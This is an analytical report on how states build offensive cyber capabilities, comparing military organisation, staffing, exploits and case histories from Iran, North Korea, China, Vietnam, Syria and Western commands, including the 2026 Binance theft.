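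Public research on cyber commands is recent and mostly Western. *Preparing for Cyber Conflict* (Pernik, 2018) was the first public comparison of military cyber organisations in Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway, and it appeared eight years after US Cyber Command opened.

### People

A command needs people to find vulnerabilities, write and test tools, run operations and maintain its own systems. Smeets lists many other jobs that governments tend to forget. Support staff register accounts and buy products from private companies. Linguists and country specialists help the operators understand the target and predict how its staff will react to an intrusion. "Targeteers" propose targets, estimate the harm to bystanders and check that the operation will not interfere with another. Strategists have to ask whether success would achieve anything. For example, Cyber Command could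 wipe an Iranian oil company's server without changing Iran's foreign policy.

In states that operate under law, lawyers also take part at every stage. Lawyers helped write the mission checklist and authorisation procedure for Operation Glowing Symphony, the 2016 American campaign against Islamic State's use of the internet. They can only approve what they understand, so operators and commanders have to spend time explaining their plans. Malware that spreads by itself is especially hard to approve because nobody can call it back.

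Governments disagree about how long it takes to train a working operator. Smeets said in his Hear This Idea interview that some expect a six-week course to be enough, while others have concluded that it takes at least a year. Many of the best hackers learned by playing with computers as children, which is difficult to turn into a curriculum. Armed forces like routines that make behaviour predictable, whereas hackers often succeed by doing something unexpected. Smeets also said that skills fade without use, so a unit that trains well but never operates will get worse.

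Even the United States reportedly has too few experts. Mark Montgomery is a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. In the institute's media call *Findings of the Commission on Cyber Force Generation* (2026), he admitted that he had been wrong to say that American cyber forces simply had too few people. Someone from the NSA had told him that the numbers were closer to adequate than he implied, and that the shortage was of "masters", the highest of three skill levels, above apprentices and journeymen. More recruits will not fix that for years, because they start as apprentices.

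Montgomery complained that the armed forces test applicants' fitness but not whether they can program. The Navy tries to steer recruits with outstanding test scores into nuclear propulsion. The services also pay cyber staff at different rates, so an operator may sit beside a less qualified colleague who earns more. The NSA and private companies then hire away many of the best. But in interviews with scores of people, provided by the commission's co-chair Joshua Stiefel, frustration with how the government organises cyber work was a bigger reason for leaving than pay. If that is right, a rich state cannot solve the problem with higher salaries alone.

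### Exploits

Rob Joyce of the NSA told a conference that "persistence and focus will get you in" to any large network without a zero-day, and that other routes are often easier, less risky and more productive. He was disputing the popular idea that states use zero-days as a "master skeleton key". Smeets also cites Jason Healey of Columbia University, who estimated in 2016 that the US government was keeping probably dozens of zero-days a year, rather than hundreds or thousands.

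Zero-days also vary widely in value. One in a Microsoft product may give access to computers all over the world, while one in an obscure browser may be useful against only a few people in one country. Even a very good one is often only the first of several flaws that attackers have to use in sequence. Smeets thinks that for military commands, using known flaws before the target fixes them is often as important as finding new ones.

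Joyce's advice is more useful to some attackers than to others. He ran a large, experienced organisation that could be persistent, and a small team might gain more from a powerful zero-day than the NSA would. Known flaws also suit an attacker who can strike soon. A command preparing for a war five years away cannot count on a flaw that the target may fix next month, so it needs to keep its access alive or hold other flaws in reserve. WannaCry and NotPetya, which both used a leaked American exploit, show how much one exceptional exploit can add to the damage.

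### Toolset and infrastructure

Writing a tool is usually easier than being confident that it will work. Smeets quotes the security specialist Dan Geer, who thinks finding an exploitable flaw is easier than knowing what a tool will encounter inside the target and how to cope with it.

Smeets distinguishes the infrastructure for running an operation from the infrastructure for preparing one. Attackers need web domains, email accounts, servers that send instructions to the malware, and similar resources to run an operation. This infrastructure can be as basic as a single rented server, and attackers usually abandon it after a failure. More careful services carry out separate operations to hijack legitimate web servers for later use.

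Preparatory infrastructure lasts longer and is harder to copy. Much of it consists of databases for finding targets. GCHQ, for example, keeps one on computers used by network engineers and administrators around the world, because these people have access to so much else. The most experienced services have also invested heavily in software that maps other people's networks. A new command can buy servers in an afternoon, but it lacks the maps that older services have built over years of spying.

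Cyber ranges are expensive for a similar reason. Companies sell ready-made cloud ranges that are good enough for many courses, but a military unit that wants to rehearse an attack has to reproduce the particular network it plans to enter. In his Hear This Idea interview, Smeets put the cost of many European ranges at a few million and the US Army's at a billion. He did not say what these figures cover or over how many years, so they indicate a large gap but not an exact ratio. A realistic range also requires good intelligence, because its builders can reproduce only what they know about the target. This is why the makers of Stuxnet needed such detailed knowledge of Natanz.

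### Organisation: the Dutch and British cases

The Netherlands opened its Defence Cyber Command in June 2015, after years of deep cuts to the rest of its armed forces. A small investment in cyber allowed ministers to show that a shrinking military was still modernising. The command spent less than about €25 million a year on its force, near the middle of the range for NATO members.

The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Defence Cyber Command* lists defensive, intelligence and offensive capabilities for the command, but Dutch law lets only the intelligence services break into foreign networks in peacetime. The command may not even explore the systems it would have to attack in a war. If a war came, it would have to take over access from the military intelligence service. It would also need what that service's staff had learned about the target but never written down, because the login details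 are of little use without that knowledge.

The Dutch have tried several ways around this. They built a cyber range and joined international exercises, but these only partly imitate real operations. They also planned to recruit 150 civilian specialists as reservists, but had appointed only 30 by November 2018 and 72 by October 2019. Reservists need security vetting, and they cannot quickly learn a target that others have studied for years. Joint teams of soldiers and intelligence staff were a better idea. They would work under the intelligence law in peacetime and under military command when Dutch forces deployed, but the defence ministry did not try them on its missions in Mali or Iraq.

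The command has since done some domestic work. Before the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague, it took part in Operation Orange Shield, in which the defence ministry ordered its operational units to support civilian organisations. JAPCC's *Run-Up to the NATO Summit*, an article from a NATO-accredited air power centre, describes the operation but also reports gaps in legal mandates and cultural differences between the armed forces and other parts of government.

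Britain put its military and intelligence hackers in one organisation, the National Cyber Force. *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (Devanny, Dwyer and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a joint programme that GCHQ and the defence ministry reportedly set up in 2014. The government pledged £250 million in 2018, announced in November 2020 that the force was operating, and planned to have 3,000 staff by 2030. The force also includes people from the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the defence ministry's science laboratory. Because it is allowed to act in peacetime against terrorists, criminals and hostile states, its staff can practise on real targets, for instance by interfering with a terrorist's phone.

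Combining the organisations did not end the rivalry between them. Devanny and colleagues describe a long fight between GCHQ and the defence ministry over who had authority over particular operations. In 2021 the force's commander came from GCHQ, but the defence ministry was due to provide more of the money. Some operations needed the foreign secretary's approval and others needed the defence secretary's. The government also planned to move the headquarters to the north of England, which risked losing some of the few highly skilled people the force depended on. Devanny and colleagues asked whether the growth to 3,000 would bring in more top-level operators or just a lot of less skilled ones.

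Smeets treats the British arrangement as a sign of a serious capability, and he is probably right that daily work keeps people in practice. But comparing Britain with the Netherlands does not isolate the effect of organisation, because Britain also has a much larger intelligence agency and closer ties to the United States. In 2019, a year before the National Cyber Force opened, Britain's national auditors reported that British cyber operations had significantly weakened Islamic State, so the full merger was not necessary for that result. Outsiders still have very little evidence of what the merged force has achieved.

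A comparison within the Netherlands is more convincing. The Dutch intelligence services recruit from the same population as the military command, and their joint cyber unit broke into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014, so the country evidently had people who could do such work. The command lacked permission, practice and access, though the intelligence services may also have attracted better people.

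### The growth of US Cyber Command

The Pentagon began building its Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out Cyber Command's operations, in 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026) records that the force reached full operational capacity in 2018, with 133 teams and around 6,200 people. In 2022, the Pentagon received authority for up to 14 more teams. Some teams attack, while others defend military networks or provide analysis and planning.

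GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, found almost 440 organisations conducting cyberspace operations for the Pentagon, with about 61,000 military and civilian staff and more than 9,500 contractors. That workforce is roughly ten times the size of the 2018 mission force, mainly because the audit covered defence and the running of military networks as well as attack. Estimates of a country's "cyber troops" that mix these jobs can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. An earlier GAO audit, which Defense Daily covered in *Army Facing Risks With Rapid Stand Up of New Cyber Warfare Units*, found that the Army had created new cyber and electronic warfare units so fast that they were short of staff.

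General Joshua Rudd, who leads Cyber Command and the NSA, told senators that the mission force meets readiness standards but is "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026). He acknowledged that the Pentagon had not fully foreseen what continuous, large-scale operations would require. His reforms, known as CYBERCOM 2.0, are meant to produce more of the experts that Montgomery said were missing. They include a new organisation to manage talent, a centre for advanced training and another for innovation.

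The commission that Montgomery discussed doubts that such reforms will be enough. The army, navy, air force and marines each recruit and train their own cyber staff, and each has other priorities. Cyber Command's leaders have had authority over bonuses and assignments since 2017, but only "in coordination with" the heads of the services. Stiefel said this condition had prevented them from using that authority. The commission proposed a separate cyber service with about 20,000 active-duty personnel and 6,000 civilians. Its initial cost would be $10 billion to $11 billion, compared with the $7.7 billion the Pentagon requested for all cyberspace operations in its 2027 budget.

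Montgomery had reason to stress the failures of the present system, because the commission set out to plan a new service and he had already argued for one in earlier reports. Rudd, as the commander, had reason to reassure the senators. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former Cyber Command officials think the mission force is already adaptable and that a new service would disrupt it. But Rudd and the commission agree that the United States needs more experts, which makes that finding more credible than the case for a new service.

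A small state that puts all its hackers in one agency, however, can avoid the American quarrel between four services, so American costs and timetables are a poor estimate of what a newcomer would need. Montgomery said China has, by most estimates, about ten times as many offensive operators as the United States, though he accepted that this does not make China ten times better. He expects AI tools to make each operator more effective, which could make the difference in numbers matter more.

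### Why allies seldom share cyber weapons

Smeets, in *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, warns new commands not to expect allies to lend them much of what they cannot build. One reason is that if a borrower uses an exploit carelessly and the victim finds it, the software's maker may fix the flaw, and the lender loses the exploit too. Allies also tend to use the same software, so a borrower could turn the tool against the lender, who might not be able to tell who was responsible.

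According to American University, Smeets concludes that sharing makes sense only if the two states agree on how to use the tool and the borrower cannot use it against the lender. Otherwise, helping the ally develop its own skills is usually better. The reviewer, Jake Sepich, thinks Smeets underestimates how many products only adversaries use, citing the Ukrainian accounting software through which Russia released NotPetya. The objection is reasonable, but the example is a poor one because NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine. Sharing would be safer when the tool works only on equipment that the adversary has and the allies do not.

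NATO's cyber arrangements do not require members to hand over their tools. A state that volunteers for an operation carries it out itself and gives the alliance only the effect. About a year after NATO's cyber operations centre opened, CyberScoop's *NATO cyber-operations center will be leaning on its members for offensive hacks* reported that the alliance was still working out how to pool these contributions. Members may also object to what their allies do in their networks. Smeets, in *NATO allies offensive cyber policy*, proposed an agreement on when one member may carry out effect operations in another's networks.

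Very close partners do cooperate. The United States and Israel worked together on Stuxnet, and Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on developing cyber capabilities in 2016. But all three countries already had strong intelligence services. Such cooperation does little to spread capability to newcomers, because they have less to offer in return and allies have less reason to trust them with their best tools.

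### How far the findings apply outside the West

Smeets's evidence comes largely from Western organisations, because Russian and North Korean officials rarely give interviews to researchers. His interviewees may also be biased. For example, a Dutch officer who wants wider powers has a reason to blame the law for the command's problems.

Much of the difficulty of building a Western cyber command comes from the need for precision. According to American University, Smeets expects states with modest skills and few legal constraints to do without that precision. They are more likely to attack whatever their existing tools work on than to choose a target first and build tools for it.

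A state that works this way can do without much of what PETIO includes. It needs few lawyers and targeteers, and less testing, because it does not have to promise that bystanders will be safe. It also needs less intelligence about any one target. It still needs people who can break into networks and an organisation that lets them do it often. Smeets's conclusion that the barriers are too high for many states is therefore well supported for lawful, targeted operations, but much less so for crude ones.

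### Restraint or inability

A command that has never attacked anyone may be unable to, or its government may prefer not to. A government that could attack might hold back because it fears setting a precedent or harming bystanders, or because it thinks an attack would achieve little.

There is good evidence that states known to be capable sometimes hold back. Chatham House suggests that caution may explain why the United States did not retaliate against Iran for flooding American banks' websites in 2013. The United States also decided against cyber operations in Libya in 2011 because it feared setting a precedent, although it had already shown with Stuxnet that it could damage a well-protected target. These examples do not show that states that hold back are usually capable.

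Another reason for states to hold back is doubt that cyber operations are useful. Chatham House cites Maschmeyer's finding that four of five Russian cyber operations in Ukraine between 2014 and 2022 had no measurable strategic value. The head of the British army said in 2022 that "you can't cyber your way across a river". A government that believes this may keep a cyber command for appearances or as insurance and seldom look for a chance to use it.

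Inability leaves different traces from restraint, such as unfilled posts, failed operations and a lack of access to foreign networks. The Dutch command clearly fits this pattern, although its inability began with restraint. Chinese behaviour looks more like restraint. Rudd told senators that Chinese operators are infiltrating American infrastructure so that they can attack it in a crisis. A state that has such access but does not use it has completed at least the first stages of an attack.

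The most informative evidence would come from a government that lifts its legal restrictions on offensive cyber operations. Before that, a capable command and an incapable one may both do nothing, so inactivity is very weak evidence about capability. It is much better evidence afterwards. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose outsiders think a command is equally likely to be capable or incapable. Suppose also that, within three years of getting permission, a capable command would have a 70 per cent chance of carrying out a publicly known effect operation, and an incapable one a 10 per cent chance. Three years without such an operation would then reduce the probability that the command is capable from 50 to 25 per cent (0.3/(0.3 + 0.9)).

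Clingendael's *Need for balancing offensive and defensive cyber operations* (2019) observed that a growing number of states were relaxing their restraint because they saw offence as the best defence. If restraint had been the main obstacle, many new attackers should have appeared since then. Yet the suspected attackers in EuRepoC's data for the second quarter of 2026 came from only seven named countries, none of them a Western democracy. This somewhat supports inability as the explanation, but the evidence is weak because many of the newly permitted operations target hackers' own servers, and neither the states nor the hackers have much reason to publicise them.

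Ukraine is a partial counterexample because it went from a perceived score of zero to disruptive operations within about a year. A country with many skilled programmers and a strong reason to fight can evidently start causing disruption quickly. Those operations do not show that Ukraine could also sabotage a specific power station.

Japan's 2025 law will be a useful test of whether legal limits or a lack of skill and staff held back its cyber units. If the units begin to disable attackers' servers regularly within a few years, legal limits were probably the main obstacle. If they have the authority and the targets but keep failing to disable them, or cannot fill their posts, a lack of skill or staff is the better explanation.

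## How Iran, North Korea and other states built their programmes

Iran erased data on tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Arabia's national oil company about two years after Stuxnet came to light. North Korea carried out its first known destructive attack about 13 years after setting up its first cyber unit. China has been hacking for longer than Iran, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case of Chinese sabotage. The histories of these programmes help explain the differences and show how far money and technical talent account for success.

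### Iran

By 2010, Iran already had amateur hackers who met on web forums and defaced foreign sites. In December 2009, after months of protests over a disputed election, a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army redirected Twitter's visitors to a page of its own. How closely the group worked with the government is still unclear.

The discovery of Stuxnet gave Iran's leaders a reason to organise this talent. They set up a cyber defence command in late 2010, and in March 2012 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace. A month later another attack erased data at Iran's oil ministry.

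On 15 August 2012 a wiper called Shamoon disabled about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco. The attackers struck on the eve of a religious holiday, when many staff were away. Oil kept flowing because the malware hit office computers, not industrial control systems. American officials blamed Iran, which denied it. Kaspersky found so many programming mistakes that it took the programmers for skilled amateurs. For instance, the code was meant to overwrite files with a picture of a burning American flag, but it wrote only a fragment of the picture. In a 2013 document that later leaked, the NSA concluded that Iran had learned from an earlier attack on its own oil industry. Iran may have taken little more than the idea from that attack, but having the idea is a large part of building a wiper.

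Much of Iran's early talent came from private companies. Between late 2011 and mid-2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of 46 American banks and other financial firms with traffic. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged seven people over the attacks, all employees of two Iranian computer companies that worked for the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. One of the seven had also got into the control system of a small dam in New York State, but he could not have opened its gate, which was disconnected for maintenance.

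Ten years after the Aramco attack, Iran's hackers were more patient but still used simple methods. American investigators found that Iranian hackers had been in the Albanian government's network for about 14 months before they encrypted and erased its files in July 2022. They had entered through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed in 2019. In late 2023 a group linked to the Revolutionary Guards took over dozens of industrial controllers with weak or factory-set passwords, many at American water utilities. The hackers mostly put a political message on the screens. No publicly known Iranian operation against machinery approaches Stuxnet or the Russian attacks on Ukraine's grid.

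### Iran at war in 2025 and 2026

During the twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran used its hackers mainly to support its missile strikes and propaganda. According to the Middle East Institute, they hijacked Israeli security cameras to assess damage and adjust missile targets, while their AI-generated messages in Hebrew seem to have reached few people. CyberScoop reported that the security company SecurityScorecard analysed 250,000 messages from more than 178 pro-Iranian groups and found that their response, which appeared disjointed, involved a good deal of coordination.

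The United States and Israel began a much larger war on 28 February 2026, and at first Iran's state hackers did very little. Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) cited analysts who took the inactivity as a sign of how much Iran's capabilities had declined. An analyst in CU Times' *Iranian hacking groups go dark during US Israeli military strikes* (2026) called the government's digital retaliation "nonexistent". ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, instead said in *Cyber Tensions Rise as Hacktivist Activity Surges Following Iran Strikes* (2026) that the hackers were quiet because Iran's internet had been largely down for four days and the strikes had damaged its means of command.

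ThaiCERT's explanation has held up better. Iran topped EuRepoC's list for the second quarter of 2026, which would be surprising if its hackers had lost their skills. But thirteen incidents in three months of open conflict is not many, and it's hard to know how much harm they did. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* argues that Iran called on volunteer hackers partly to make its capabilities look greater than they are. Early in the war, SecurityWeek reported that a security company had found that many of the data breaches hackers boasted about were fake.

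Iran's opponents gained more from hacking than Iran did. According to The Irish Times' *‘It’s all hands on deck’* (2026), Israel had broken into nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and used them to gather intelligence before it assassinated Khamenei. Iran had also hijacked cameras, but Israel had years of access and an air force that could act on the intelligence. *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a mid-2026 assessment by the security company SentinelOne, describes long-term access to foreign networks as Iran's most valuable cyber asset, because Iran can use it for spying now and disruption later. If so, a count of attacks will understate what Iran could still do.

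### North Korea

North Korea set up a cyber unit in 1998, according to *Kim Jong Un's secret cyber army*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *Z chudobnej diktatúry je kybernetická veľmoc* (2026), a report by the Slovak television channel ta3, dates the programme's foundations to the 1980s, under the state's founder, Kim Il Sung. Both may be right, since a state has to train computer scientists before it can staff a unit. Kim Jong Un came to power in 2011 and raised the unit's status. In 2013 he called cyber warfare, together with nuclear weapons and missiles, an "all-purpose sword".

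North Korea begins selecting its hackers when they are children. Defectors told Reuters that officials pick 150 to 200 pupils a year, some aged 11 or 12, to study computer science. At 17 the best go to leading universities, and after more screening a few join the military's cyber unit. Others write software remotely for foreign companies. Successful hackers can earn trips to China, flats in Pyongyang and party membership, and their unit may keep up to 30 per cent of what it steals. One of the main sources for this account, Kim Heung-kwang, trained hackers for the state but fled in 2004, so he cannot have seen the later programme from inside.

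The school system probably trains only some of the people who work in North Korea's cyber operations. South Korea's intelligence service estimated in 2024 that these operations employed about 8,400 people. At 200 pupils a year, the schools would take 42 years to train that many even if every pupil became a hacker, and the defectors say that most do not. Either most of the staff come by another route, or the estimate includes many support workers and remote programmers.

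*How North Korea built the world’s best army of hackers* (Yeung, 2026) describes the November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures as the programme's introduction to the world. Sony was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. The hackers erased much of the company's data and published its emails and unreleased films. By then, North Korea's hackers had been practising on South Korean targets for at least five years. South Korea blamed the North for flooding government websites in July 2009, destroying data at the Nonghyup bank in April 2011, and wiping tens of thousands of computers at banks and broadcasters in March 2013.

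North Korea's hackers then turned mainly to theft. In February 2016 they tried to transfer almost $1 billion out of Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. They later moved to cryptocurrency, which is easier to steal because no bank can reverse the transfer. The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea’s TraderTraitor hackers* (2026) lists five earlier thefts that the FBI attributes to the group it blames for the Binance attack.

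Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports an estimate by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis that suspected North Korean hackers stole more than $13 billion between 2021 and 2026. Spread over six years and 8,400 staff, that is roughly $260,000 per person a year. The Binance theft accounts for nearly half of the total, and the per-person figure does not deduct frozen funds or the money launderers' share. Even so, a programme that brings in anything like this much easily pays for itself, whereas other states' cyber commands have to compete for a budget.

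### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. Lee (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, puts the loss at 22 per cent of North Korea's 2025 gross domestic product, which implies an economy of about $29 billion.

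*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the company's own investigation to describe an operation that took five months. In June an engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets (its stores of cryptocurrency) downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the hackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they offered another engineer a job at an invented company, interviewed him several times and sent him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a script that emptied the first five wallets within four minutes.

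People disagree about how much AI mattered. After the theft, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026), but he has an obvious interest in blaming a general trend rather than his company's security. In *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, Roberts (2026) concedes that there is no evidence AI agents carried out the theft, but he thinks its speed and the rapid dispersal of the money suggest that the hackers were using AI to improve their methods.

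Ori Segal, who runs a security company, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He argues that the only new element was that the victim had AI. The tampered software, fake recruiter, malicious file and reused passwords were all familiar, he says, and "none of it required a model". Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, also stresses the victim's side, because the first engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement while looking for an AI coding tool.

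Speed is weak evidence for Roberts's view, because an ordinary script can empty a wallet in seconds. The launderers moved the money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but the tracing company Elliptic thought this was probably conventional automation under human supervision. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks North Korean hackers, told Greig that this group quickly passes stolen money to Chinese criminals, so the speed of the laundering may not be evidence about the hackers.

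Segal is probably right that the operation didn't require AI, but the hackers may still have used it. They could have used a model to write malware or invent the recruiter's online profile, and they destroyed many of their traces. It is also unclear how much effort Binance's AI tool saved them. Hackers have always looked for accounts and tools with wide access inside a company, and an administrator's password might have worked just as well.

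The theft is better evidence of patience than of precision. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If each was a separate attempt, about one in 58 succeeded, and the hackers needed only one success. They also didn't have to strike on a particular day. Getting into a well-defended company and staying there took great skill, and sabotage starts the same way, but stealing money requires no knowledge of turbines or safety systems.

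### China

China began with far more people than Iran or North Korea, and built institutions that put their work to use for the state. Its armed forces were planning for network warfare in the 1990s, and Blessing's data, which start in 2000, include a Chinese cyber force from the first year. At about the same time, students and other amateurs formed "patriotic" hacking groups that attacked foreign websites during political disputes. Chinese espionage against American military contractors was well known by the mid-2000s.

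Hacking contests helped China's government find good vulnerability researchers. Chinese teams won so often at foreign contests that in 2018 the government stopped them from competing, which kept their discoveries at home. The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese contest, opened in Chengdu that November. The first winner showed how to take over an iPhone through a web page. Apple fixed the flaws about two months later, but by then someone had used them to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that American officials had traced the spying to the Chinese government and the method to the contest.

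Since September 2021, companies that sell software or hardware in China have had to report any vulnerability in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of it. The ministry may therefore know of a flaw before a fix exists. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Cary and Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in Chinese use of zero-days. The link is plausible but hard to prove, because victims can rarely tell whether an attacker found a flaw independently or learned of it from a government report.

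Private contractors do much of China's state hacking. In February 2024 someone published several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a company that sold stolen data and hacking tools to Chinese police, intelligence and military customers. Its founder had belonged to one of the patriotic hacker groups of the 1990s. Its staff complained about low pay. The company often broke into a foreign government's network first and looked for a buyer afterwards. In 2025 American prosecutors indicted eight of its employees. They said the company had worked for at least 43 police and intelligence offices and charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

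At these prices a provincial police office can afford foreign espionage. i-Soon could sell stolen email to many customers, but hardly anyone would pay it to study one power station for two years. The contractor market therefore helps explain the volume of Chinese spying better than it explains China's access to American infrastructure, which seems to be the work of more disciplined teams.

The clearest early Chinese cyber operation meant to disrupt or damage its target rather than spy on it was a flood of traffic that hit GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for several days in March 2015. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced it to equipment on the same network as China's censorship system.

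### Vietnam and Syria

Vietnam, a middle-income country, has built a strong cyber-espionage programme. A group called OceanLotus has spied on Vietnamese dissidents, foreign companies and neighbouring governments since about 2012. In early 2020 FireEye caught it trying to break into Chinese government email accounts, apparently to learn about the new coronavirus. Facebook later linked the group to an IT company in Ho Chi Minh City, so Vietnam seems to use contractors too. The army opened a cyber command in January 2018, several years after the spying began.

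Vietnam has skilled hackers. A team from Viettel, a telecommunications company owned by the defence ministry, won the international hacking contest Pwn2Own in Toronto in 2023 and in Ireland in 2024. There is no public evidence that the winners hack for the state, but a country that can produce such a team could presumably train people for operations that disrupt or destroy computer systems. No such operation by Vietnam has come to light. The government's known targets suggest that it mostly wants information about critics, competitors and China, and destructive attacks would not provide it.

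Syria's programme stayed small, although the government had powerful enemies and cared little about its reputation. The Syrian Electronic Army appeared in 2011, early in the uprising against Bashar al-Assad, who praised it in a speech that June. It is unclear how much control the state had over the group. In April 2013 it hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and American share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. That August it made The New York Times' website unreachable for hours. Both attacks began with phishing emails. Other Syrian hackers spied on the opposition, but no Syrian group is known to have destroyed data on a large scale before Assad fell in December 2024.

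### How long it took

The table shows the time from the first known decision, unit or operation to the first operation that destroyed data or equipment. It leaves out traffic floods and defaced websites. It includes the Dutch military command for comparison. A question mark means the date is uncertain.

| State | Start | First known destructive operation | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran | 2010? | August 2012, Saudi Aramco | about 2 years? |
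| North Korea | 1998? | April 2011, Nonghyup bank | about 13 years? |
| China | before 2000? | none confirmed | over 26 years so far |
| Vietnam | 2012? | none known | about 14 years so far |
| Syria | 2011? | none known | none in about 13 years |
| Netherlands | June 2015 | none known | over 11 years so far |

The start dates are the weakest part of the table. Counting North Korea from the 1980s would lengthen its lag to more than twenty years. Iran's two years run from Stuxnet, but its hackers had been learning for most of the previous decade, so a state without such people should not expect to develop as quickly.

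Iran's lag was short because it began with one of the easiest kinds of destruction, a wiper in an office network, and had a strong motive to retaliate quickly. China had a much more capable programme but less reason to destroy anything, so a short lag does not mean a better programme. Two years is a fair estimate of how fast a government that wants to retaliate, and already has hackers, can do expensive but crude damage. These cases give no estimate for precise industrial sabotage, because none of these states is publicly known to have succeeded at it.

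### Why wealth and talent are not enough

Wealth does not easily explain North Korea's capability. The Dutch economy is more than thirty times as large, yet the Dutch cyber command has done far less. North Korea's government kept paying for hackers for decades and gave its hacking programme first pick of the best pupils. A gifted Dutch programmer can choose between the army, the intelligence services and a well-paid job at a bank, but Kim Heung-kwang told Reuters that in North Korea it does not matter whether a pupil wants to be a hacker.

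Talent matters, but a state can partly create it. Craig found a statistical link between programming skill and military cyber units, but it doesn't separate countries that already had skilled people from those that trained them on purpose. Skilled people also need an employer that lets them work. Vietnam, the Netherlands and North Korea all have very good hackers, but only North Korea is known to have used them for destructive attacks.

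Tolerance of risk may be the larger difference. North Korea was already under heavy sanctions when it attacked Sony, and further American sanctions did not stop it. Its operators could fail, get caught and try again, which gave them years of practice that a more cautious government would not have allowed. Iran accepted similar risks when it attacked Aramco. This is close to Nye's argument that weak and isolated states have less to lose. The histories support him on which states will risk an attack, but they give less support to the idea that attacking well is cheap, since North Korea needed more than a decade of investment before it did much damage.

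Syria shows that hostility and tolerance of risk are not enough either. Assad's government had both, but it had no long-established training programme, and the civil war drove many educated people abroad. We cannot tell from one failed case which of these two weaknesses mattered more.

Researchers study Iran and North Korea because they succeeded, which makes it hard to tell how often their approach works. If thirty poor states had given hacking high priority and accepted the risks, and only two had got anywhere, the histories of those two would read just as they do now. High priority and a willingness to take risks would seem to explain their success, even though the same approach had failed in the other 28 states. Abandoned programmes leave few traces, so nobody knows how many there have been.

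Outsiders also tend to infer that a government prioritised hacking from its hackers' success, which risks circular reasoning. For North Korea there is independent evidence of that priority, including the school selection and Kim's statement of 2013, which came before the largest thefts. A fairer test would choose states by their situation in 2010, before anyone knew the results, and then look for evidence of what each had tried. Cuba, Venezuela and Myanmar would be good candidates, since all three have faced sanctions and none has become a leading attacker. If they tried hard and failed, the barriers are higher than North Korea's success suggests, but if they never tried, their lack of success is weak evidence about the barriers.

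## Spyware, leaked tools and hired experts as ways around the barriers

The British government estimates that about 100 states have bought commercial hacking tools, mostly spyware, yet outsiders blame only seven states for repeated damaging cyberattacks. Governments can also copy tools that other states have lost, or hire people who learned to hack in another country's intelligence service. These shortcuts have made it much easier to spy on phones, and a leaked American exploit helped cause some of the most expensive cyber damage on record. There is no public evidence that anyone has bought a working attack on the machinery of a particular power station or factory.

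### How many governments have bought spyware

The best public list comes from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In *Why Does the Global Spyware Industry Continue to Thrive?*, Feldstein and Kot (2023) found that at least 74 governments bought spyware or digital forensics tools between 2011 and 2023. Digital forensics tools extract data from phones that police have already seized, so some of the 74 may be unable to hack a phone remotely. But the list also omits any purchases that journalists, researchers and leaks have not exposed. Feldstein's 2020 inventory had 65 governments, but it covered only spyware vendors, so the two totals cannot be compared to measure growth.

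Of the 74 governments, 44 were autocracies and 30 were democracies. Feldstein and Kot say autocracies are far more likely to buy. The V-Dem project, whose categories they use, counted about 90 countries of each kind in 2022, so roughly 49 per cent of autocracies and 33 per cent of democracies were buyers. The true gap may be larger, because purchases by democracies are easier to discover.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, estimated in April 2023 that more than 80 countries had bought such tools in the previous ten years. The Record reported that the estimate drew on classified intelligence as well as public sources, so it presumably includes purchases that Carnegie could not see, but outsiders cannot check it. According to IET, the estimate also covers hackers for hire. In January 2025 the head of American counterintelligence, Michael Casey, told Breaking Defense that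 "nearly 100" nations had bought phone spyware. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026) reports that the British agency raised its figure to about 100 in April 2026.

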